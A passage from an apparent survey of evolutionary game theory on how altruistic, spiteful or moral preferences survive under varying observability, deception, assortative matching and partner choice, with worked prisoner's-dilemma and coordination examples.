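Sethi and Somanathan's formula shows how such a race could start. In the running dilemma, suppose λ is 2, so that the weight on an opponent is (2aⱼ − aᵢ)/3, and everyone has a coefficient of 0.55. They put a weight of 0.183 on each other's payoffs, which is enough for mutual cooperation, and they would defect against a materialist. Suppose a few people with a coefficient of 0.9 then join them. Because the newcomers' coefficient is higher, the incumbents put a weight of 0.417 on their payoffs and cooperate whatever the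 newcomers do. The newcomers put a weight of only 0.067 on the incumbents' payoffs and defect. In these encounters the newcomers earn 3.5 and the incumbents earn 0. Since the newcomers can also cooperate among themselves, they take over.

These invaders can exploit the population because they have the highest coefficient of altruism in it. In Levine's model, the threat came from people who were slightly more generous than a selfish player but whom the incumbents still treated well. Here it comes from players more altruistic than the incumbents, because each player judges others against her own standard, and a player with a high standard gets more goodwill than she gives.

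The race in this example stops after one step. Once everybody has a coefficient of 0.9, no entrant with the same λ and a different coefficient can do better than they do. Danielson's cycles suggest that such races don't always end this way. Based on the simulations, Danielson expects interaction built around reciprocity to be "complex, non-optimal, and resistant to change".

### How sharp the line must be, and how hostile

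In the running dilemma, a player can draw a sharp line between her own type and everyone else without hating outsiders. Suppose she puts a weight of 0.2 on her own type's payoff and 0.15 on everyone else's. She cares about everyone, and only slightly less about other types. But 1/6 lies between the two weights, so she cooperates with cooperators of her own type and always defects against others. An entrant can earn at most 1 from her. She is protected because her concern drops as soon as the other player's type differs from hers, and the size of the drop hardly matters.

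Concern limited to one's own type still harms players of other types. A population might contain two such types, each of which cooperates with its own kind and defects against the other without provocation. A type with share s of the population then earns an average of 1 + 2s. At equal shares both types average 2, although everyone would earn 3 if they all cooperated. Equal shares are also unstable, because whichever type becomes slightly more common earns more and crowds out the other.

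Basing concern on others' generosity seems more natural than basing it on whether they share one's type. In Rotemberg's model, for example, people expect a minimum of altruism from others and become hostile to anyone who falls short. Suppose everyone puts a weight of 0.2 on the payoff of anybody whose coefficient is at least 0.2, and no weight on anyone else's. If entrants put a fixed weight on all payoffs, incumbents always defect against those with a weight below 0.2, who therefore earn at most 1. Entrants with a higher weight are readier to cooperate than the incumbents are, so they cannot exploit the incumbents. Mutual cooperation is then safe from every entrant with a fixed weight, and nobody is hostile to people more generous than themselves.

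This minimum standard works only if generosity is a fixed trait. An entrant who is generous to most people, and so meets the standard, but who puts a weight of just over 1/6 on the incumbents' payoffs, can earn about 3.08 from them in a mixed equilibrium. To guard against him, incumbents must consider how he treats people like them as well as how generous he is in general, which brings back the distinction between one's own kind and others.

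In other games, mild favouritism isn't enough. To keep entrants out of a population on convention B, an incumbent must be willing to give up a payoff to deny a stranger one. Her weight on the stranger's payoff must be −1 or lower, meaning she would be willing to give up a dollar to cost him a dollar. Even the spiteful fifth of Levine's population, with a coefficient of −0.9, would not go that far. Here the sharp distinction does amount to group hostility, and it preserves a custom that is worse for everybody. I find this a much less believable explanation of how bad conventions persist than the usual one, that people have no way to switch conventions together.

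## What happens when preferences are hidden or only sometimes seen

Many of the results so far depend on players recognising whom they face. An AB1 player protects cooperation by defecting against a known defector, and a K protects it by telling other Ks from strangers. Entrants must also recognise each other for the secret handshake to work. Suppose nobody can see anyone's type, so observability p is 0. Players still know how common each type is, but they have to treat everyone alike.

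### When nobody can see

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya prove that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, and every strict equilibrium is stable. In the running games, both conventions and mutual defection are therefore stable, and mutual cooperation is not. With outcome-based preferences and full observability, mutual cooperation was stable, but convention B and mutual defection were not.

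The first half of the result can be shown with only one kind of entrant. Suppose some action would earn more against the population's average play than the incumbents earn, and a few people enter who prefer that action whatever happens. The incumbents can't single them out, so the entrants earn more as long as play stays close to what it was. In the dilemma, cooperators may be willing to punish a defector, but they don't know which of their opponents is one.

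Suppose the incumbents always play an action that is a strict equilibrium. An entrant who sometimes plays something else lowers his payoff in nearly every meeting, and can gain only in the rare meetings with other entrants. He can't save the better action for those meetings because he doesn't know when he is in one.

An equilibrium that is not strict may or may not last. At p = 0, the test is whether any rare mutant strategy could do better than the incumbents' strategy, as in the original theory, where evolution acts on actions. The mixed equilibrium of the two-convention game fails this test, as it did in the original theory.

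Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2001 that when preferences are hidden, the population's overall play must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. In the same year, Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo found that evolution favours selfish preferences if players meet at random in a large population. Herold and Kuzmics note that these conclusions differ because people can act selfishly without having selfish preferences. Someone with a weight of 0.1 on the other's payoff always defects in the running dilemma, so selection doesn't favour selfish players over her.

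Gamba's *On the Evolution of Preferences* (2011) explains why concern for others brings no advantage when preferences are hidden. If players correctly anticipate how others behave, a selfish player always gets the highest material payoff available against them. An altruist or a spiteful player could do better at p = 1 only because opponents saw her preferences and changed their behaviour.

Bester and Güth's game shows how this advantage shrinks as preferences become harder to see. Suppose incumbents recognise an entrant with probability p. If her weight leads her to do slightly more, only those who recognise her respond, so the average response is p times what it was under full observability. The cost of departing from her selfish best reply is the same as before. Balancing the two effects gives a stable weight of

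w* = pk / (2 − pk),

which is the earlier formula with pk in place of k.

| Observability p | Stable weight, k = 1/2 | Stable weight, k = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | −0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.143 | −0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.026 | −0.024 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both altruism and spite fade smoothly to nothing. In games with finitely many actions the change can be much more abrupt.

### A handshake that sometimes fails

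Let p be the probability that a player observes an opponent's preferences. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya show that, for pure outcomes, much of what holds when preferences are always or never observed also holds when p is near 1 or 0. An inefficient outcome is unstable if p is close enough to 1, and an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs is unstable if p is close enough to 0. An efficient strict equilibrium is stable at every p because the incumbents who defend it play the same action against everyone, whether or not they observe their opponents' preferences.

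The exception is that an inefficient strict equilibrium, though stable at p = 0, can become unstable as soon as p is above 0. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's example is a coordination game with these material payoffs:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Play A | 6 | 0 |
| Play B | 5 | 2 |

Everyone playing A and everyone playing B are both strict equilibria. The A equilibrium gives higher payoffs, but B is safer because its average payoff against an opponent who chooses by coin toss is 3.5, compared with 3 for A.

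Suppose everyone plays B, and let in a few people who are indifferent among all outcomes. They play A when they recognise another entrant and B otherwise. Incumbents never meet anyone who plays A against them, so they have no reason to change. When two entrants meet, there are three possibilities:

- Both recognise each other, with probability p², and each gets 6.
- Only one recognises the other, with probability 2p(1 − p). That one plays A and gets 0, while the other plays B and gets 5.
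- Neither recognises the other, with probability (1 − p)², and each gets 2.

An entrant therefore averages 2 + p + 3p² against other entrants. This exceeds 2 whenever p is above 0, so the population playing B is unstable however rarely people see each other's types. When only one entrant recognizes the other, the one who plays A gets 2 less and the other gets 3 more. Each entrant is equally likely to be on either side, so one-sided recognition raises their average payoff.

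In the two-convention game it costs both of them. If only one entrant recognises the other, they choose different conventions and get nothing. The same entrants then average

3p² + 2(1 − p)² = 2 − 4p + 5p²

against each other. At p = 0.4 this is only 1.2, and it exceeds 2 only when p is above 0.8. Below that level, a small group of entrants can't displace incumbents who insist on B. Playing A against the incumbents earns 0 instead of 2, and saving A for each other earns no more than B does.

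In both games, entrants recognise each other independently, so two who meet do as well as if each had chosen A at random with probability p. A handshake can therefore work at very low p only if switching from the old action to A with a small probability raises the pair's average payoff. It does in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's game, where the pair's total rises from 4 to 5 when one player chooses A and the other B. In the two-convention game, the same choices lower the total from 4 to 0.

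By the same reasoning, mutual defection in the running dilemma is unstable for every p above 0. A cooperator and a defector together get 3.5, while two defectors together get 2. Entrants who cooperate only when they recognise another entrant average 1 + 1.5p + 0.5p² when matched with each other, or about 1.16 at p = 0.1.

These gains can be very small, though. In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's game, if entrants are 1% of the population and p is 0.01, they earn only about 0.0001 more than the incumbents. Such a population is unstable under the theorem, but even a slight disadvantage to being an entrant would protect it.

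### Why cooperation needs complete certainty

Mutual cooperation in the dilemma fails for every p below 1 if all preferences are outcome-based. At p = 1, only AB1 players could sustain it, and they defect if they have any doubt about their opponent.

Suppose a few people who always defect enter a population of AB1 players. An AB1 player who doesn't recognise her opponent now defects, because he might be a defector. Even if she recognises him as another AB1 player, he may not have recognised her, in which case he will defect. So she defects against him too, and all cooperation ends.

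Players with a threshold below 1 can tolerate some doubt, but entrants can exploit them, as they can at p = 1, by cooperating just often enough that these players keep cooperating.

The practical loss may again be slight. Suppose everyone has a threshold of 0.98 and p is 0.5. A player who can't see her opponent's type keeps cooperating as long as defectors make up less than 2% of the population. Someone who always defects earns 3.5 from half the incumbents and 1 from the half who recognise him. His average of 2.25 is well below the 3 that incumbents earn from each other. Cooperation is still formally unstable because the most successful entrant earns 3.01.

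The running dilemma therefore has no stable pure outcome between p = 0 and p = 1, because the handshake destabilizes defection, and doubt or exploitation destabilizes cooperation. Heller and Mohlin find that games like the prisoner's dilemma have no stable configuration in this range, even when people mix strategies or differ in type. They suggest that analyzing these games might require a weaker notion of stability or a model that follows the population over time.

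### Rare signals and unreliable signals

The result that a tiny p can destroy a strict equilibrium depends on how informative each observation is. In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, people seldom learn an opponent's type, but when they do, they are never wrong. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, considers signals that reveal almost nothing about the opponent's preferences, and all strict equilibria are then stable, however often people receive them.

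Errors help the incumbents because an entrant lowers its own payoff when it mistakes an incumbent for another entrant. This can happen even when the signal is fairly accurate. Suppose that in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's game everyone always receives a signal of the opponent's type that is right 99% of the time. The incumbents always play B, and the entrants play A whenever the signal indicates another entrant.

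Entrants now average about 5.93 against each other. Against incumbents, they play A by mistake 1% of the time and average 1.98, while incumbents earn 2 from each other. Entrants therefore earn more than incumbents only if they make up more than about 0.5% of the population. Below that share, they meet each other too rarely to make up for what they lose through mistakes against incumbents.

I find the fallible signal more realistic, because a glance or a manner of speaking will sometimes mislead. If the signal is fallible, an inefficient convention is safer from very small groups than the original result implies. But the barrier is still only half a percent, so in a population of a thousand, six people who arrived together could pass it.

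### When concern can depend on the opponent's type

Letting preferences depend on the opponent's type makes no essential difference at p = 0. A person might want to cooperate with Ks and punish everyone else, but if she never learns who is a K, she can act only on an average of those preferences. Herold and Kuzmics report that a stable outcome must still be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs when p is 0 or almost 0, and that strict equilibria are still stable at 0. If p is high enough, any symmetric outcome that pays more than the minmax value can be stable. As p rises between these extremes, the set of stable outcomes grows gradually in some games and jumps in others.

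The table shows where each pure outcome is stable. The cut-off values come from applying Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's test to each game directly.

| Everyone plays | Stable with outcome-based preferences | Stable if preferences can depend on type |
|---|---|---|
| Convention A | At every p | At every p |
| Convention B | For p up to 0.8 | At every p |
| Cooperate in the dilemma | Only at p = 1 | For p above 0.2 |
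| Defect in the dilemma | Only at p = 0 | Only at p = 0 |
| B in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's coordination game | Only at p = 0 | Only at p = 0 |

Cooperation gains most, because a K player cooperates with anyone she doesn't recognise, whereas an AB1 player must first be sure of her opponent. Defectors still fall behind once p is above 0.2. Below 0.2, no preferences can sustain cooperation, since even incumbents who punish every defector they recognise will recognise too few of them.

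Fully discriminating incumbents who play convention B need hardly any observability to earn more than an entrant. An entrant who always plays B earns 2 from incumbents who don't recognise him and nothing from those who do, so he averages 2(1 − p). He can also guarantee himself 1.2 by mixing between the two conventions. For any p above 0, both payoffs are less than the 2 that incumbents earn from each other.

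B in the coordination game is also a strict equilibrium, but it is harder to protect. A player who chooses B gets at least 2 whatever the opponent does, and incumbents earn 2 from each other, so they cannot push an entrant's payoff below their own. Hostility can preserve a bad equilibrium only if entrants lose something when incumbents refuse to play it with them.

### Who decides what can be seen

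So far p has been a fixed number that the modeller chooses. Larry Samuelson, whom Gamba quotes, argued in 2001 that the indirect evolutionary approach could answer its critics only if observability was "endogenously determined within the model".

An entrant who imitates a K's appearance may fool Ks even if they are excellent at recognising ordinary strangers. If Ks mistake him for one of their own with probability i, he earns 3.5i + (1 − i) from them by defecting, which exceeds 3 if i is above 0.8. Using a single value of p for all types leaves out this possibility.

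One reply is that the theorems describe a medium run, in which preferences have had time to spread but nobody has yet learned to copy the signs that go with them. Behaviour must then adjust faster than preferences, as the approach already assumes, and preferences must change faster than the signs that reveal them. The second condition may hold for a blush or a tone of voice that is hard to fake, but it seems doubtful for a style of dress or a stated creed, which a defector can adopt quickly.

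Heller and Mohlin respond to Samuelson's challenge by letting deception evolve together with preferences. Level 1, the lowest level of mental sophistication, requires no resources, and each higher level requires more. Those resources might go to feeding a larger brain, or to learning to deceive instead of learning something useful.

When two players meet, the more sophisticated one may deceive the other, with a probability that depends on their levels of sophistication. A successful deceiver sees the opponent's preferences and can make her believe anything about what he will do, and she chooses her best reply to that false belief. If the deception fails, or if the players are equally sophisticated, they see each other's preferences and play an ordinary equilibrium.

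Heller and Mohlin first show that if everyone in a stable population plays the same action, everyone is at level 1. Sophistication reduces an agent's payoff and brings no benefit in such a population, so a less sophisticated entrant who always played the usual action would do better.

The question is then whether a deceiver can do better. Let E be the efficient payoff and g the most that a player can gain by deviating from the efficient action alone. A player whose sophistication costs k, and who fools level-1 opponents with probability q, earns at most

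E + qg − k.

An entrant fails to beat the incumbents if g is no greater than k/q. A pure efficient outcome therefore lasts if g does not exceed the effective cost of deception, which is the lowest value of k/q. If g exceeds it, entrants who are indifferent among all outcomes can invade by deviating when they deceive an incumbent and playing the usual action otherwise.

This proof requires a punishment action that keeps the opponent below the efficient payoff whatever he does. Examples are flooding the market when firms compete on quantity and contributing nothing in a public goods game. The incumbents are a more general version of AB1 players. They are indifferent between the efficient action and the punishment if the opponent is certain to play the efficient action, and they strictly prefer to punish if he might not.

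The construction also helps with a question that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's general theorems left open. With full observability and no deception, an efficient pure outcome can last in a game of any size, even if it isn't an equilibrium in material payoffs, provided that a punishment action exists. Heller and Mohlin use a stricter standard of efficiency, under which no pair of actions, even two different ones, may give the players a higher total payoff. They need this because they let several types enter at once, and entrants of two different types can coordinate on different roles when they meet.

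Heller and Mohlin conjecture that if deception takes too little effort, play in the dilemma cycles endlessly, as naive cooperators attract deceivers, cooperation declines, and naive cooperators later return. Cooperation does not simply give way to defection, because the handshake still undermines defection.

This only partly explains where observability comes from, because the model still assumes that people see each other perfectly when nobody deceives them. When Heller and Mohlin let players in meetings without deception see each other's types only with probability p, mutual cooperation in the dilemma is unstable for every p below 1, even if deception would lower a player's payoff too much to be worthwhile.

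The victims of deception in Heller and Mohlin's model are also unusually gullible, since a deceiver can make them expect an action that nobody in the population ever plays. As a next step, Heller and Mohlin propose a model in which each type gives off a signal, sophisticated players can copy the signals of less sophisticated ones, and everyone draws correct inferences from the signals they see. Deceivers in that model would be much more like the imitator who troubles the Ks.

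### Paying to avoid deception

Heller and Mohlin also allow preferences to depend on the opponent's type, which lets a whole population remain vigilant. An outcome with payoff V can now last at a higher level of sophistication, n, if two conditions hold. The cost of level n must be less than the difference between V and the payoff incumbents can hold a stranger to with a single punishing action. The gain from deviating must also be less than the effective cost of deceiving someone at level n.

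In the running dilemma, the gain from defecting is 0.5. Suppose level 2 costs 0.2 and fools level 1 half the time. The effective cost of deceiving naive players is then at most 0.4, which is less than the gain, so a population of naive cooperators is not stable. Suppose also that level 3 costs 0.6 and fools level 2 half the time, and that higher levels cost too much to be worthwhile. Deceiving a level-2 player then costs an extra 0.4 for a half chance of success, an effective cost of 0.8, which is more than the gain. A population of level-2 players who cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else is therefore stable, and each member earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8.

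Everyone would be better off if they all gave up vigilance, but a cooperator who drops to level 1 alone becomes a different type, and the others defect against her. With outcome-based preferences, they would have no reason to treat her differently as long as she cooperated, so her payoff would rise by 0.2 and her type would spread.

Heller and Mohlin show that deceivers and their victims can also coexist. In their game, two peaceful players get 1 each, two aggressive players get nothing, and an aggressor who meets a peaceful player gains at the other's expense. Each type is peaceful towards its own kind and aggressive towards everyone else. A more sophisticated player always passes for one of its opponent's kind, and then attacks.

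Suppose the aggressor gets 1.6, the victim gets 0.5, and reaching level 2 lowers a player's payoff by 0.55, with higher levels lowering it too much to be worthwhile. The population settles at half naive and half sophisticated. Naive players average 0.75, because they get 1 from each other and 0.5 from deceivers. Sophisticated players average 1.3 before the 0.55 is subtracted and 0.75 after. If naive players became more common, deceivers would do better than them and increase until the population was evenly split again. Deceivers therefore do no better than the people they exploit, and both get less than the 1 that everyone would get in a peaceful population without deception.

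## What the results assume about play, matching and populations

In Heller and Mohlin's model, players give up some payoff for the ability to deceive. Ordinary rational choice takes effort too, because a player has to work out a best reply to each new opponent. DiGiovanni and colleagues deduct a penalty for that effort from players' payoffs and include competitors who avoid it.

### Players who ignore their opponents

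In their version of Bester and Güth's game, two kinds of player compete. Rational players put a fixed weight on the other player's payoff, as before. Fixed-action players choose the same number whoever they meet, and their opponents know that number in advance.

Visible spite does not benefit a player whose opponent never adjusts his choice. With k = −1/2 and m = 1, a player who puts a weight of −0.2 on her opponent's payoff earns 0.1607 against a selfish opponent, because he lowers his choice in response. Against someone who always chooses 0.4, she earns only 0.1596, less than the 0.16 that selfish players earn with each other.

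If thinking carries no payoff penalty, neither altruists nor players who always choose the same action can drive the other out. With k = 1/2, altruists with the stable weight of 1/3 choose 0.75 and earn 0.469 each, and an entrant who always chooses 0.75 earns the same. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no entrant earns more than players with a stable weight. The same is true of players who always choose the selfish equilibrium action, and no strategy does strictly better than all its rivals.

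The tie breaks if being rational lowers a player's payoff even slightly. Players who always choose 0.75 then earn more than the altruists and become more common. But once everyone always chooses 0.75, someone who always chooses 0.6875 earns 0.473 instead of 0.469, and others can undercut her in turn. This stops only at 0.667, the selfish equilibrium, where nobody gains by choosing a different number. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, when rationality lowers payoffs, always playing the selfish equilibrium action is the only stable strategy in any symmetric game where each pair of weights has a single equilibrium and best replies are unique.

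Altruism and spite return when people play several games. A fixed-action player loses some payoff for each different number she has to remember, while a rational player can use one weight in every game. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten over 30 rounds, with two versions of the game and a penalty of 0.00001 for rationality. With k = 1/2 in one game and −1/2 in the other, a penalty of 0.0015 per number was enough for rational players with a non-zero weight to take over, however often each game was played. With that penalty, total payoffs were as high as in any of the simulations if the game with negative k made up at most 70% of play. At 90%, the population became spiteful and its payoffs were close to the lowest. With smaller penalties per number, the population often swung between selfish rational players and fixed-action players who exploited them.

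These results require the penalty for each number to be about a hundred times the penalty for rationality. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this difference by arguing that people learn to reason once, but must learn a separate rule for each situation and recognise when to use it. They also suggest that reinforcement-learning agents trained together might acquire altruistic or spiteful preferences in a similar way, because training often penalises complex strategies.

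The same charges can protect inefficient outcomes from the secret handshake. An entrant who uses it must treat different opponents differently, which is more complex than always doing the same thing. Suppose this added complexity lowers an entrant's payoff by 0.01 in the two-convention game. Entrants into a population that always plays B then average 2 + ε − 0.01, so they do worse than the incumbents whenever they make up less than 1% of the population. With the same deduction, mutual defection is safe from groups of entrants that make up less than 0.5% of the population.

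Mutual cooperation is less stable if the cooperators are AB1 players, who have to monitor their opponents. Monitoring slightly lowers their payoff, so players who always cooperate without monitoring replace them. Defectors can then exploit these unconditional cooperators. K players avoid this problem because they defect against every other type, including cooperators who don't monitor.

### Meeting one's own kind

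When people meet at random, a rare entrant hardly ever meets another entrant. Relatives, neighbours and former schoolmates meet each other more often than they would at random. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this difference with an index of assortativity, σ, the probability that a very rare entrant meets someone of its own type. For full siblings who inherit their preferences from their parents, σ is 1/2, and for half-siblings it is 1/4. If a fifth of graduates go into business with a former schoolmate and the rest choose partners at random, σ is 1/5 for values learned at school.

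Preferences in this model are hidden. An entrant who plays y among incumbents who play x therefore earns

(1 − σ)π(y, x) + σπ(y, y).

Alger and Weibull compare this with the utility of a type they call *homo moralis*:

u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The first term is the player's own material payoff. The second is the payoff she would get if the other player acted as she does, weighted by κ, her degree of morality. If κ equals σ, she maximises what a rare entrant would earn. Once the incumbents play the action that is best by this standard, no entrant can earn more by playing a different one.

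Alger and Weibull prove that *homo moralis* with κ = σ resists every entrant who would act differently, provided that its best replies are unique. They also prove that a type can be invaded if it always settles on one action that is not an equilibrium for *homo moralis* with κ = σ. When σ is above 0, selfish players can be invaded for this reason in many games where each player's action affects the other.

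In the running dilemma, a defector who enters a population of cooperators earns 3.5(1 − σ) + σ, which is below 3 when σ is above 0.2. A cooperator who enters a population of defectors earns 3σ, which is below 1 when σ is below 1/3. The same calculation for the other games gives these ranges.

| Everyone plays | Resists entrants when σ is |
|---|---|
| Convention A | anything |
| Convention B | below 2/3 |
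| Cooperate in the dilemma | above 0.2 |
| Defect in the dilemma | below 1/3 |
| B in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's coordination game | below 1/3 |

Half-siblings could settle on either cooperation or defection, but full siblings only on cooperation. If the lone defector's payoff is 5, defection lasts only when σ is below 1/4, and cooperation only when σ is above 2/3. Between these values no pure outcome lasts, and *homo moralis* randomises.

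### Whether altruists do as well

Altruists who put a fixed weight of σ on the other's payoff often act just like *homo moralis*. In Bester and Güth's game, both choose m/[2 − k(1 + σ)]. With k = −1/2, m = 1 and σ = 1/4, they choose 0.381, while selfish players choose 0.4. Hidden preferences and assortative matching thus favour restraint in a game where visible preferences and random matching favoured spite.

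Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, looked for games in which the two types disagree, and found a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's theorem. In one of their games, two people contribute to a joint project where the larger contribution matters more. With σ = 1/2, *homo moralis* players contribute 1.5 each and earn 3.75, while entrants who choose between 1.45 and 1.55 by coin toss earn 3.7512. The theorem holds if entrants must have concave utility functions, which rules out preferences like those of these entrants.

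A second objection concerns games with no pure equilibrium. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) point out in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* that *homo moralis* counts as stable by default in these games, since there are no payoffs to compare. Alger and Weibull had already noticed this and called it a "walk over".

Allowing mixed strategies solves that problem but makes "acting alike" ambiguous. A player who randomises could imagine the other player copying whatever action she ends up taking, or randomising independently with the same probabilities.

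Whether she imagines him copying her action or randomising separately matters in the dilemma where the lone defector gets 5. When σ and κ are both 0.6 and she imagines him copying her action, she always cooperates, and the population earns 3. Altruists with a weight of 0.6 can then invade by cooperating about 79% of the time, which earns them 3.016. If she instead imagines him randomising separately, she cooperates 87.5% of the time, the same rate as those altruists among themselves.

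Akdeniz and colleagues prove that this agreement is general. When *homo moralis* imagines separate randomising, every equilibrium between two such players is also an equilibrium between two altruists with weight σ. They conclude that *homo moralis* cannot defeat altruists while behaving very differently from them. Alger and Weibull's analysis of finite games assumes separate randomising, so the ranges in the table are unaffected.

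But altruists can have further equilibria, some of which can be invaded. With σ = 0.18, altruists with a weight of 0.18 can cooperate in the running dilemma, because a weight of 1/6 is enough. Defectors then earn 3.05 and invade. *Homo moralis* would not cooperate at that value of σ. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that morality beats altruism, but the equilibria of *homo moralis* are still a more exact guide to which outcomes last.

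Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that this mechanism explains human morality. People extend moral concern to non-relatives, and they are better than other animals at working out each other's preferences, so it is less natural to assume that human preferences are hidden.

### Choosing partners

Alger and Weibull take the degree of assortativity, σ, as given. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (latest version August 2026), people choose whom to play with, so σ depends on their preferences. An outcome is stable if each pair plays an equilibrium and no two people would both prefer to leave their partners for each other. Partners may toss a coin to decide who does what. A type is dominant if it earns at least as much as any rival in every stable outcome, whatever the two types' population shares.

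When preferences are visible, convention B disappears even among selfish players, because two people playing B would both gain by pairing up to play A. Selfish players in the dilemma cannot escape defection this way, since neither would keep an agreement to cooperate. Players of the parochial efficient type, who care only about their joint payoff with their own kind, can cooperate and earn 3, while selfish players earn 1.

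A second dominant type is "morally constrained selfish". A player of this type has utility equal to her own material payoff if the pair's total is as high as possible, and 0 otherwise. Her selfishness protects her from exploitation. Suppose the highest total is 10, but one partner gets 8 and the other 2. Someone who cares only about the total is content with 2, but two morally constrained players who each get 2 would rather leave their partners and take turns getting the 8 with each other, averaging 5.

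Ordinary altruists have no such guarantee, because for every fixed weight strictly between 0 and 1, another type does better in some game. For example, altruists with a weight of 0.5 cannot sustain cooperation in the dilemma where the lone defector gets 5.

Efficiency here means the highest total payoff for the pair, even if the partners choose different actions. Mutual cooperation is therefore no longer efficient when the lone defector gets 7. Partners do better by taking turns defecting, which gives each an average of 3.5 instead of 3.

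When preferences are hidden, people see only labels, which show how common each type is among those who carry them. A proposal to change partners must then be attractive even if people of other types accept it and behave badly. Suppose the efficient roles have payoffs of 4 and 2, and a morally constrained player is stuck with 2. She would average 3 by taking turns with someone like her, but only 1 with someone who always insists on the better role. If fewer than half of those with her label share her type, she stays where she is. The morally constrained type can therefore lose to rivals in any game where the roles have different payoffs and the efficient arrangement is unique apart from who takes which role.

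The parochial efficient type stays dominant because she loses nothing by leaving an outsider to look for others of her own type. In every stable outcome, people pair up with others with the same label, and any group that includes parochial efficient players plays efficiently. A selfish player in the running dilemma cannot belong to a group where everyone cooperates, because she would defect. The types therefore separate, even though nobody could see them directly, and the cooperators earn 3 while the selfish players earn 1. By contrast, mutual defection was stable with random matching and hidden preferences.

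This result depends on the labels being trustworthy. People in the model cannot choose their labels, so a defector cannot adopt the cooperators' label. Partner choice makes it valuable to recognize cooperators, but does not explain why defectors fail to imitate them.

The same paper describes two other results. In 2025, Avataneo, Norman and Persico studied visible preferences under random matching. They found that the five principles of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgement, generically span the set of stable preferences. In 2026, Avataneo found that selection favours universal moral concern when people are unlikely to meet the same partner again, and concern for particular people when repeat meetings are likely.

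### Separate populations

When Tu and Juang draw each player from a separate population, entrants can appear in several populations at once. The entrants fail if those in at least one population earn less than the incumbents there. Once that group dies out, entrants in the other populations lose any advantage they had at its expense.

When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be Pareto efficient. This requirement is weaker than efficiency in a single population, where a symmetric game has only one efficient payoff. Suppose convention A gives buyers 3 and sellers 1, convention B gives buyers 1 and sellers 4, and everyone gets nothing if they fail to coordinate. Switching conventions would help one side and hurt the other, and both conventions are strict equilibria, so both are stable.

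This would change if each person were a buyer half the time and a seller the other half. Under convention A, people would then average 2. Entrants who used A with incumbents and B with each other would average 2.5 in their own meetings and could displace the incumbents. A custom that favours one side can therefore last longer when people never change sides.

When preferences are hidden or very rarely observed, Tu and Juang's conditions for stable pure outcomes match those for a single population. Only Nash equilibria in material payoffs can be stable, and strictness is enough to guarantee stability only when preferences are completely hidden (p = 0).

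Near full observability, the efficiency condition is weaker than under full observability and excludes only outcomes that could be improved for everyone at once. Suppose both sides get 2 under convention B, while A gives buyers 3 and sellers 2, and a mismatch still gives both sides 0. If p is 1, entrants on both sides can use A among themselves. The buyers gain and the sellers lose nothing, so B is unstable. If p is even slightly below 1, entrants sometimes fail to recognise each other and mismatch. The entrant sellers then earn less than incumbent sellers and die out, so the entrants cannot displace B.

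### Following the population over time

The stability test covers the arrival of a few entrants, but not how the population changes afterwards. One obstacle to tracking those changes is that two types may have several equilibria, and their growth rates depend on which one they play. Norman (2004), in *Dynamically Stable Preferences*, removes this ambiguity by making observation slightly inaccurate. Each player has a bias, a number added to the subjective payoff from one of two actions, and sees both players' biases with a small error. Because neither knows exactly what the other has seen, only one equilibrium remains when the errors are small enough. If the biases would allow two strict equilibria with exact observation, the players choose the risk-dominant one, which is safer when each is unsure what the other will do.

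Norman then applies the replicator dynamics, under which a type's share grows if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's coordination game, unbiased players choose B because it is safer. Two players choose A if their biases towards it add up to more than 1. Players with a bias of 0.6 therefore play A with each other and B with unbiased players, which is the secret handshake. Norman proves that in coordination games, the set of populations playing the better equilibrium is stable, meaning that a population close to the set stays close and moves back towards it. The set of populations playing the worse equilibrium is not stable.

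The result for the prisoner's dilemma depends on strategic complementarity, which the running version has. In that version, players with a bias towards cooperation of between 0.5 and 1 match their opponents, and two of them cooperate if their biases add up to more than 1.5. If everyone has a bias of 0.9, they all cooperate, and they defect against anyone who defects, who then earns 1. The mixed equilibria that let entrants exploit conditional cooperators no longer arise, so cooperation doesn't need players with a threshold of exactly 1. Norman proves that populations near a set of cooperative populations stay near it, though they may not return to it, and that no stable set supports mutual defection.

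If the lone defector gets 5, the game lacks complementarity and mutual defection is stable. No bias then makes a player cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, because the bias adds the same amount in both cases. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found cooperation stable in this game too, but they allowed players any preferences over outcomes. Norman's dynamics make conditional cooperation more believable only where a simple bias can produce it.

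### Preferences for particular odds

Players in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model judge a mixed strategy by its expected utility, so they mix only when they are indifferent. In the prisoner's dilemma where the lone defector gets 7, the efficient strategy is to cooperate with probability 5/6, and that indifference makes it unstable.

Without expected utility, a player can prefer certain odds to either action on its own. *Homo moralis* sometimes does, because her utility depends on the square of her own probabilities. Suppose incumbents cooperate with probability 5/6 among themselves and follow these rules with others:

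- If the opponent cooperates less than 5/6 of the time, they defect.
- If the opponent cooperates exactly 5/6 of the time, they accept any probability of cooperating up to 5/6.
- If the opponent cooperates more often, they cooperate with probability 5/6.

An entrant who cooperates less than 5/6 of the time earns at most 1 from the incumbents. One who cooperates exactly 5/6 of the time earns at most 3.08, which is what incumbents earn from each other, and one who cooperates more often earns less. Two entrants who meet cannot average more than 3.08 either, so the mixture is stable.

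In every symmetric game with two actions, if preferences need not follow expected utility, a pure or mixed strategy is stable exactly when it is efficient, so each of these games has a stable outcome. The stable pure outcomes are the same as under expected utility, because efficient pure outcomes were already stable and inefficient ones remain unstable.
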